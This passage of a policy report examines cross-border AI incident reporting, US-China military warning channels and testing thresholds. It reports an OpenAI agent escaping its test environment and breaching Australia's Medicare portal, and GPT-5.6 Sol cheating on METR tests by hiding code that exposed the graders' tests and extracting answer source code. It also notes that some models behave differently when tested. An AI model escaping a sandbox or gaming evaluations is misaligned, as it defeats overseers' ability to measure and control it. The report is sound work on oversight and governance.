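- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

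Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report such incidents to the authorities of the EU country where they happen. The deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident is widespread or disrupts critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so these deadlines will have little practical effect until then.

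Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories also agree to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

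California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model, or tampering with or theft of its weights, counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, with the threshold for such a risk set at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The only category that does not depend on harm is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

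The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, has written the most international definitions of AI incidents and hazards. An event is an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard if it could plausibly do so. The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that reports from different countries can go into the same database. The framework is voluntary and sets no deadline for reporting.

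The Medicare breach might not have counted as a serious incident under the binding rules. Nobody died, the portal did not break down, and Services Australia initially rated the impact as low. On the published facts, the breach does not meet any part of the Californian definition. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches comes closest, but OpenAI could have disputed the word "serious". It is also doubtful whether the code applies to an internal model's actions in Australia. Under the OECD's definitions, the breach was at least a hazard.

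A short list of questions, like the one health officials use, would probably have identified the incident. An AI version might ask whether the harm is serious, whether the system behaved unexpectedly, whether another country was affected, and whether people elsewhere are using the same model. In June, the answers to the second and third questions would have been yes, no matter how low the agency rated the damage.

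Even when these rules require a report, they generally do not require one state to inform another, except within the EU. Under the AI Act, national authorities that receive a report about a high-risk system must immediately notify the European Commission, through arrangements based on the EU's product-safety alert system, which circulates warnings among member states. Australia would receive nothing under this procedure. California's law allows officials to pass reports to the US federal government but does not require it, and does not provide for reports to foreign governments.

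Two broader rules of international law do not clearly require states to report AI incidents to each other. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI asks the states that ratify it to exchange information about AI's risks to human rights and democracy "as appropriate", but it does not define an incident or set a deadline. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that Albania should have warned British warships about mines in its waters. A lawyer could cite that case to argue that a state must warn others of a known danger from its territory, but no international court has applied the principle to an AI system.

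### From the company to a foreign government

Before a government can report a company's AI incident to other states, the company must tell it about the incident. The United States, where OpenAI is based, has no federal law or regulation requiring AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The White House accord on superintelligence, which leading American companies signed in September 2026, sets no reporting deadlines. According to Delo, the incident channel that the United States and China agreed that month has the same weakness, because companies in both countries do not give their governments the information they would need to use it.

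An AI treaty could copy the nuclear convention's rule on who must report. Each party to that convention must report accidents involving its own activities or those of "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control". Under the same wording, the American government would have had to notify Australia about OpenAI's agent. It would first have needed a domestic law requiring OpenAI to report to Washington, so states would have to impose a reporting duty on companies to meet their own duty under the treaty.

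Relaying everything through two governments and an international body would be slow in an emergency that develops in minutes. The company could instead send the same notice to its own government and the affected organisation at the same time. OpenAI wrote directly to Services Australia, but to an inbox that also received hoaxes. The IAEA keeps a list of nuclear contact points, which must be available at all times. A similar list for AI would cost little, and it would have given OpenAI an address that was staffed at 2.42 in the morning, when its email arrived.

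The first report can be short. It would need to identify the company and model, say when the incident happened and when it was discovered, list the systems the model reached, and say whether the model is still running. The likely cause and the corrective measures can follow. The AI Act explicitly allows an incomplete first report for high-risk systems. California also asks whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model, which is useful to know because the public had no access to the model behind the Medicare breach.

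Once it has a report, the affected state can fix the weakness, look for other intrusions and ask questions. Under the convention on nuclear accidents, the reporting state must answer such questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. If it breaks the convention, another party can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless it opted out of this when it joined. The convention does not provide for fines. A similar AI agreement would depend on governments reporting incidents because they want to receive warnings in return.

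### When the clock starts

The table applies existing time limits to the Medicare dates. It treats the breach as reportable under each rule and leaves out who would have had to report to whom. One column counts from the event, on 18 June, and the next from the latest possible date of discovery, 12 August.

| Time limit | Due, counted from the event | Due, counted from discovery | How late the notice of 10 September was, from discovery |
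|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: forthwith | 18 June | 12 August | 29 days |
| EU, disruption of critical infrastructure: 2 days | 20 June | 14 August | 27 days |
| Health: 48 hours to assess, 24 to notify | 21 June | 15 August | 26 days |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach: 5 days | 23 June | 17 August | 24 days |
| California and EU, general limit: 15 days | 3 July | 27 August | 14 days |
| Aviation, preliminary report: 30 days | 18 July | 11 September | On time, by one day |

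The OECD framework is omitted because it sets no deadline. Aviation's 30-day limit runs from the accident, while the EU and Californian limits run from awareness or discovery of the incident.

OpenAI met only the longest of the deadlines that start at discovery. But most of the delay came before discovery, which took 55 days, compared with 29 days from discovery to the report. If OpenAI had reported on the last day of a 15-day limit, Australia would still have heard 70 days after the event, or 60 days after it with a five-day limit.

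Companies cannot report an incident they have not noticed, so a deadline counted from the event can expire before they know about it. A 15-day limit from the intrusion on 18 June would have expired 40 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. Aviation rules can count from the accident because people notice when an aircraft crashes. An AI agent's intrusion may leave no sign except a few lines in the records of a test, and OpenAI found this one only when it went back through those records.

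If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, it never starts for a company that does not look for incidents. Companies that monitor their agents carefully would therefore have more reporting duties than those that do not. Negotiators could reduce the advantage of not looking by requiring developers to monitor their agents, and by counting the deadline from when a company knew or should have known of an incident. They could also require an explanation from any company that discovers an incident more than, for example, 30 days after it happened. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to explain why its monitoring missed the breach for 55 days.

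The word "discovery" also needs a definition. According to ITPro, OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". If the reporting period starts only when a company is certain, the company can postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate. Starting the period at reasonable suspicion and accepting a short first notice would make such delays harder.

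The same problem can arise in government. Services Australia read the email on the afternoon of 11 September. The health rules' two periods would have given it until the afternoon of 14 September to assess the report and notify an international body, but it did not confirm the breach until 15 September. The agency's record with other incidents is far worse. Australia's federal auditor found that it had reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after becoming aware of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Australian law already limited assessments to 30 days, so a treaty deadline would not by itself make an agency prompt.

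### Objections to reporting

Companies worry that incident reports could expose trade secrets. A foreign government could hand a report to its own developers, who might learn how a rival trains or tests its models. This is a weak objection to a first warning, which can leave out model weights, training data and methods. The nuclear convention already lets a state supply details in confidence, and California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. The objection is stronger for later reports on causes, because if a new training method made a model behave dangerously, other developers would need to know about the method to avoid it. The Future Society suggests that trusted intermediaries, modelled on the centres through which companies exchange information about cyberattacks, collect reports from several companies and remove identifying details before sharing them. But there are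 only a few frontier developers, so rivals might often guess whose model was involved.

Legal liability is a more serious obstacle, because a company that reports an incident may be supplying evidence against itself. Some of the London experts warned that punitive rules discourage disclosure and that purely mandatory ones can produce poor reports, written to satisfy the rules. Voluntary systems, though, tend to miss the serious cases. American aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, pilots and other staff have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within 10 days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

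Australia is trying to both encourage reports and punish misconduct. Its government commissioned a rapid review after the Medicare breach and published 18 recommendations on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the main ones. They say officials should consider protecting people who disclose incidents and near misses, in line with existing rules that limit how Australian agencies may use information about cyberattacks, and creating a new crime for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. AI researcher Toby Walsh supports criminal liability because, he said, AI companies are too wealthy for fines to hurt them.

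These aims are compatible if the law bars prosecutors from using a company's own notice against it but lets them build a case from other evidence. Lawyers might still advise silence, since prosecutors could learn from the notice where to look. Late reporting therefore has to carry its own penalty, large enough that a company is worse off hiding an incident than disclosing it.

A report can also reveal a weakness to attackers. The Medicare portal stayed online until 15 September, five days after OpenAI's email. If OpenAI had sent every government a full technical account in August, any of them could have tried to exploit the weakness. Tiered access would limit this danger. The affected state would receive the technical details at once, while other governments would learn which model was involved and what kind of behaviour to look for, and would receive more after the repair. According to Tom's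 Hardware, OpenAI's disclosure policy already puts cases that affect a third party on a separate "Slow Track", on which the company aims to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Secrecy is also risky, because other organisations may have the same weakness. Information Age counted at least five Australian federal and state websites where OpenAI's agents had reached data.

The remaining worry is that officials would receive more reports than they could handle. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of cybersecurity incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day searching old records for more incidents. If every developer did the same, a small international office could receive thousands of notices. Health officials already handle such numbers by sorting them. In an average month, according to WHO's 2023 figures, about 1,000 relevant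 signals lead to 35 new events and five rapid risk assessments. An AI office would need trained staff to sort its notices. The Future Society recommends mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses, which would reduce the number of urgent notices while preserving the early warnings.

Under these terms, the objections are mostly reasons to design reporting carefully. The objection about liability is the hardest to answer, because a government must decide in advance how much it will forgive in exchange for early information, and the public may demand punishment when an incident is serious.

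### Steps since September

Australia may soon have a national duty to report AI incidents, which could supply information for an international one. Albanese said his government would make AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The published recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, and OpenAI has said it would welcome mandatory reporting.

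An Australian parliamentary committee recommended in October that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). These experts could help where companies fail to look for incidents or to report them. Australia would have difficulty placing them at OpenAI in San Francisco without the company's consent or American help. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's AI rules. The committee is also collecting evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

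Singapore made the only new proposal specifically for reporting incidents across borders. In October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested a voluntary pilot in which countries would share reports of AI failures and near misses, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). The pilot would begin with common incident categories and a secure way to send reports. Wong wanted to supplement safety information that now comes largely from developers. Such a pilot could test whether governments classify the same event in the same way before they accept a legal deadline for reporting it. Finland and Norway, which had launched the September call for control of frontier models, said expert talks would follow but did not set a date.

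## Warning channels between rival military powers

A warning between military rivals has to arrive within minutes or hours to keep the other side from mistaking an accident for an attack. An incident report is still useful days later, because it helps other governments learn from the accident. A warning can also contain much less than a report. The government sending it does not need to know why an AI system went wrong, as long as it can say that nobody ordered what the system did and that it is trying to stop the system.

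### An intrusion at two in the morning

In a hypothetical case, an American company is testing how well an AI agent can hack, and the agent leaves its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. At 2 a.m. Beijing time, it gets into a network that the Chinese navy uses to order fuel and spare parts, and nobody in Washington knows.

1. **2.20.** Monitoring software raises an alarm. Technicians find an intruder that copies supply schedules, creates new accounts and works faster than a person could. It connects from rented servers in the United States.
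2. **2.40.** The duty commander has to judge whether the American government ordered the intrusion. It could be an accident, but an attacker would also want to know which ships have fuel. A third country could have rented the servers. The technicians can see what the intruder did, but not who wanted it done.
3. **2.50.** The commander can wait, disconnect the network or put ships on alert. If the ships prepare to sail, American officers, who still know nothing about the agent, will see a Chinese alert without any apparent cause.
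4. **3.00.** Using a warning channel, an officer in Beijing sends Washington the time of the intrusion and the server addresses, and asks whether the United States ordered it.
5. **3.30.** The American duty officer has checked with military commands and intelligence agencies. The reply is that none of them ordered the intrusion and that officials are looking for the source.
6. **4.15.** The company has found the agent and shut it down. Washington sends the time of the shutdown and a list of the accounts that the agent created, which the Chinese technicians can compare with their own records.

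In this case the victim sends the first message. That may be common, since a developer can take weeks to notice an intrusion by its own agent, as in the Medicare case. A channel therefore has to carry questions as well as warnings. The American officer also needs authority to ask about secret operations at any hour, and a way to reach AI companies immediately.

### What the Cold War agreements required

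The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in full. In a June 1963 memorandum, each government agreed to keep its end of the link working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The link used teleprinters rather than telephones, and each side wrote in its own language. Neither side had to send a message in any particular situation or answer one.

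President Lyndon Johnson used the link for a warning of this kind during the Six-Day War of 1967. Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, apparently by mistake, and Johnson was sending aircraft from a carrier towards it. He told Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin that the aircraft were only going to investigate, so that Soviet forces would not think the United States was entering the war.

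The two governments added duties in 1971, in an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each had to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Each also had to notify the other immediately of two kinds of event, if they could create a risk of nuclear war:

- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation
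- unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems or their communications

The state whose weapon was involved had to try to make it harmless. Each side also had to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its territory in the other's direction, and could ask for information about unexplained nuclear incidents. The duty to report interference comes close to what an AI agreement would need, because a government must report it even without knowing the cause. The duty to make a weapon harmless would be harder to copy, because a government controls its own nuclear weapons, while an AI agent may belong to a private company and run on servers in several countries.

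The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea restricted behaviour that could start a crisis. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and some had collided. The agreement required ships to stay well clear of one another and forbade crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Naval attachés exchanged information about collisions and other incidents, and the two navies reviewed the agreement at annual meetings. A similar agreement on AI might forbid AI agents to probe certain military networks, even during tests, and have technical officers from both sides review each year's incidents.

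A more recent precedent covers computer networks. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange notices of cyber incidents through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which operate around the clock, and to open a telephone line between senior security officials. The Obama administration used the system in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia received the message but denied responsibility.

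### What the United States and China have announced

American and Chinese leaders first discussed an emergency channel for AI in 2023 at a meeting in Woodside, California, where Chinese president Xi Jinping seemed serious about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At follow-up talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to US export controls. The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. It changed its mind in spring 2026, after Anthropic's model Mythos, which can break into government and bank networks, alarmed both governments.

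After Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, their governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House used Trump's preferred term for AI, announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council wrote "AI" in both places, although the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "SI", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports.

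This difference could cause trouble in an emergency because "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people. An officer who read the American term that way might decide that it did not cover an ordinary agent in a naval supply network. Neither text defines "incident".

The accounts also differ on whether the dialogue had already begun. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that, according to China's Commerce Ministry, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had set up the dialogue within their trade talks and held the first session. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, citing the American administration, calls the November talks the first. The White House's own text supports the Chinese version because it refers to the "next exchange".

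On 10 November Bessent said the US-China dialogue on AI should prevent misunderstandings and that the two sides would also compare ways of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not name the channel's staff or explain what would happen after an alert. The Taiwanese news site United Daily News reported that the governments had set the next session for 27 November, still as part of the trade talks.

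Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that people should be involved in major military actions, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports.

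The armed forces have a separate process. In September the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Defence officials discussed practical arrangements in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but the Pentagon did not give details of any agreement, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. By late November, officials who negotiate tariffs were responsible for the AI channel, while the officers who would have to react to an intrusion were working on a memorandum that nobody had publicly linked to AI. Unless the two processes are connected, neither might cover the invented case.

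### Jiang's proposal for a military hotline

Shortly before the September summit, Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, proposed a dedicated hotline between the US and Chinese militaries for AI incidents. The Straits Times reported his proposal in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Jiang takes part in a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019.

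Jiang is particularly worried about automated defences. One country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Over the hotline, a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last message is valuable because an officer could send it within minutes, without waiting for a company to search its records.

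He also proposed red lines around nuclear command systems and protection for energy, finance and health care. His American colleague Melanie Sisson wants only humans to be able to start certain cyberattacks. These limits would make the hotline more useful. If both governments had banned autonomous attacks on hospitals, an AI agent's presence in a hospital network would be either an accident or a violation, and the caller would have to say which. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

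The governments would also have to decide which incidents warrant a call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce far more messages, possibly hundreds if OpenAI's recent incidents are a guide, and officers might stop treating them as urgent. The naval supply network would not meet Chan's trigger until damage had occurred.

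A military hotline could instead require an immediate message after any intrusion into a military network or nuclear-related system, regardless of the damage. Sisson told VOA that leaders on both sides should contact each other quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems. Technical staff could handle other incidents.

### Unanswered calls and unsent warnings

Chinese officials left American calls unanswered in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. The Straits Times reports that Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military hotline for this reason. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. China has also used the hotline to show displeasure. According to UA.News, China suspended it in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi,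 then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and agreed to restore it only in November 2023.

New equipment would not help with this, but the governments could agree in advance on a few standard replies, such as "received", "under investigation" and "not ordered by us", and authorise duty officers to send the first two without asking anyone. They could also promise not to suspend the channel during political disputes, and to test it every day, as the Americans and Soviets tested their hotline. A government could still break these promises, but its silence would then be a clearer signal than silence was in 2023.

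A government that causes an accident does not always warn its rival. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that came down more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. India did not use the hotline between the two armies to warn Pakistan, and acknowledged the accident publicly only two days later. The missile carried no warhead and Pakistan did not retaliate. Embarrassment would be at least as strong a reason for silence after an AI accident, because the government at fault might hope that its rival would never find out.

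### False reassurance and proof

A government that ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. In October 1962, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, gave President Kennedy a similar false assurance that Soviet aid to Cuba was defensive. Kennedy had already seen photographs of the Soviet missiles there. AI makes a claim of an accident easier to believe, because AI agents do escape from tests.

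A denial alone is weak evidence of innocence. Suppose the Chinese commander thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Washington ordered the intrusion. An innocent government would always deny it, and a guilty one would deny it 95 per cent of the time. After a denial, the commander should still put the chance at about 19 per cent. Now suppose Washington also shuts the agent down and supplies a correct list of its accounts. If an innocent government could do this in 80 per cent of cases, while a guilty one would give up its access in only 25 per cent, the chance falls to about 7 per cent. These figures are invented, but whatever the figures, a message is more persuasive the less willing an attacker would be to send it.

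Warning a rival about an intrusion does not prove that the government didn't order it, because an attacker could give up one intrusion and keep another. An honest government may also be unable to show that it gave no order. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States apologised and blamed a targeting error based on bad maps, but China rejected the explanation. If an AI agent were involved, the best evidence would be the company's records of the agent's instructions and actions. Those records could reveal trade secrets or hacking methods, and the rival might suspect that someone had edited them.

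A warning channel can still work without full proof, since it only has to give a commander enough reason to wait. Waiting is safer if the intruder has visibly stopped and the other side's forces are not preparing for war. But if the rival already intends to attack, a reassuring message is dangerous because it gives the commander a reason to wait. The receiving side would therefore have to keep defending its networks while it talked.

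### What a UN-wide version would add

An American-Chinese channel would not help if an AI agent from a French laboratory got into a Russian military network, or if an Indian agent got into a Pakistani one. Outsiders can also cause a crisis between two powers that have a channel. On 25 January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket that Russian radar operators thought might be an American submarine-launched missile. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

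In May 2024 the UN opened a global directory of contact points for cyber incidents, which provides part of what a wider system would need. Governments can list diplomatic and technical officials in it. More than 100 states have joined, and UN staff send test messages to see who replies. Governments could add military contacts for AI incidents and agree on a standard first message. They could also commit to acknowledging questions, which the directory does not require.

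The messages should usually go directly from one government to the other. Sending them through a UN office would slow them down, and no military would tell 192 other states that an intruder was inside its supply network. The office could maintain the list, run exercises and pass on messages between governments that refuse to speak to each other. It might also keep a sealed record of the time and wording of each message, so that neither side could later deny receiving a warning.

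Officials could begin discussing a directory of telephone numbers, with a standard message, at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. In October the institute launched a forum on military AI as part of a centre funded by all five major nuclear powers, Boston 25 News reported. The institute cannot impose duties on states, but the directory would require little of them. China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI. The United States rejects global control of the technology, but it could join the directory without accepting any limit on what its companies build.

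## Testing and risk-management duties

Incident reports and warnings come after an AI system has done something wrong. A duty to test would apply earlier, while the developer can still change a model or hold it back. The Finland-Norway call includes mandatory tests and Singapore wants comparable methods, but neither proposal specifies what a company would have to do. The most detailed answer so far is the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. It starts with listing possible dangers, then covers the decision on release and the steps after it. A treaty could follow the same order.

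### From the first risk assessment to release

If a company were training a model that might be able to attack electricity grids, a treaty modelled on the code would require the company to complete seven steps. Each step would also place a requirement on legislators in the company's home country.

1. Identify the risk. The company works out how its model could cause serious harm, for instance by helping criminals to shut down a grid. The code requires every developer to consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large numbers of people. A state would have to put such a list into law and let a regulator add to it.
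2. Set a capability threshold. The company chooses it in advance, perhaps the ability to take over a simulated grid without human help. The code lets each company choose its own levels, provided that it can measure them and that at least one lies above what the model can already do. For a common threshold, legislators would have to give a public body the power to set it.
3. Test the model. Testers should try as hard as a real attacker would, and the code considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most tests. The law would have to say when the duty begins. If it began only at public release, it would miss internal models like the one that got into Australia's Medicare portal.
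4. Apply safeguards. The company might train the model to refuse attacks on industrial systems, or give access only to customers it has vetted. It also has to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Legislators would have to decide whether a company may publish the weights of such a model at all, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.
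5. Obtain an independent check. The code requires tests by outside experts, with two exceptions. A company can do without them if its model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed an assessment, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. A state would need to accredit evaluators and give them a legal right of access.
6. Decide on release. Under the code, the company itself judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for error, and justifies its decision in a report to the EU's AI Office. A stricter law could require a regulator's approval, as for new medicines.
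7. Monitor the model. Users may discover abilities that the testers missed. The code requires companies to look for such information and to give outside evaluators free access, and they can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 working days. A state would need the power to order a withdrawal, although nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

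The sixth step depends on whether a model must be shown to be dangerous or shown to be safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes both positions. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless. For example, a model can answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. He therefore wants tests that would convince policymakers of a danger, such as a controlled trial with untrained people. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted their own treaty, want developers to provide evidence of safety. If the evidence is inconclusive, the company can release its model under Righetti's approach but not under theirs.

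### Thresholds set by computation and by ability

Governments also need a rule for which models must go through these steps. Most treaty proposals base this rule on training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of adjustable values in the model and by the number of word fragments in its training data. Llama 3.1, which Meta published in July 2024, has 405 billion such values and learned from about 15.6 trillion fragments, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

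The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, so Llama 3.1 is covered. The model falls below the threshold of 10²⁶ in California's SB 53. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also used that threshold until Donald Trump revoked the order. Most of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start lower, from Miotti and Wasil's 10²¹ to the 10²⁵ favoured by the campaign group PauseAI. Another, by Tolga Bilge, would prohibit any model above 2.5 × 10²⁵, which would have made Llama 3.1 illegal. The lowest and highest of these figures differ by a factor of 100,000, largely because nobody has established how much computation makes a model dangerous.

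Counting computation is useful because a company can estimate the figure before it starts training, and governments can check it against the company's chips, which come from only a few suppliers. But the figure becomes a worse measure of ability every year. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, matching a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026 would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ in 2028, well below the EU's threshold. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments review their threshold in Geneva at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study computation thresholds, suggest a review every couple of months.

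A threshold based on initial training computation also misses much of what can improve a model later. A company can train the model further or let it compute for longer before it answers, and researchers disagree over whether a threshold should count this additional computation. A computation threshold can also cover a large model that has no dangerous skills.

A threshold set by measured ability avoids these problems because it concerns what the model can do. But it depends on tests, and testers can overlook a danger that nobody has thought of. Small changes in the wording of a task can also change the score considerably. Some models can tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes. The result also comes late, after the company has paid for most of the training and may have begun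 to use the model internally.

The two kinds of threshold work better together. Computation can determine which models a company must test, and the test results can determine which further duties apply. Scholefield and colleagues propose roughly this kind of treaty. A network of government institutes would oversee audits of models above a computation threshold and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Regulators would also need the power to cover smaller models with alarming abilities, which the European Commission already has under the AI Act.

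### GPT-5.6 Sol and a 24-hour threshold

Even a carefully designed test can leave a regulator unsure whether a model is above or below a threshold. In June 2026 the non-profit research group METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three very different results from the same test runs.

METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the figure is therefore not how long a model can run by itself. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR fits a curve to the results to show how the chance of success falls as tasks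 get longer, then finds the length at which it is 50 per cent.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests, at a higher detected rate than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate answers that revealed the tests METR would use to mark them. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

METR's estimates show what would follow from a hypothetical treaty that imposed extra duties on any model with a horizon above 24 hours, or three working days of human labour. The 95 per cent interval is the range of values METR considers compatible with its data.

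| How METR counts cheating | Estimate | 95 per cent interval | Estimate against 24 hours | Bottom of interval | Top of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below | Below | Above |
| Not at all; it discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above | Below | Above |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Above | Unknown | Above |

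The extra duties would not apply to the model under METR's usual method, but they would under the other two. Both of the intervals that METR gives include 24 hours, so they don't show whether the model is above the threshold. A cautious treaty could apply the duties whenever the top of the interval exceeds the threshold, which would cover GPT-5.6 Sol under every method. But 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, and a rule that relied on such a figure would cover almost any model that testers had measured imprecisely. If governments instead had to show that the whole interval lay above 24 hours, the duties would not apply to the model under either of the first two methods.

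METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left it without data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. Even without the cheating, a 24-hour threshold would be at the limit of what the tasks can measure, because the longest take a person about a day.

The best count depends on the threshold's purpose. If governments want to know whether a model can do long engineering projects, it makes sense to treat cheating as failure, because the model has not done the work. But if they are worried about losing control of the model, this method is perverse, because a model that cheats more gets a lower score and therefore fewer duties. A treaty could avoid this by requiring a separate measure of cheating, and the EU code already allows companies to include a model's tendencies in their thresholds. Negotiators would also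 have to standardize the instructions given to the model, since METR thinks these can affect how often it cheats.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It looked beyond the time horizon to other scores that OpenAI had shared and to the long-term trend. This is sensible expert judgement, but if a regulator used it to block a release, a company could challenge it more easily than a number.

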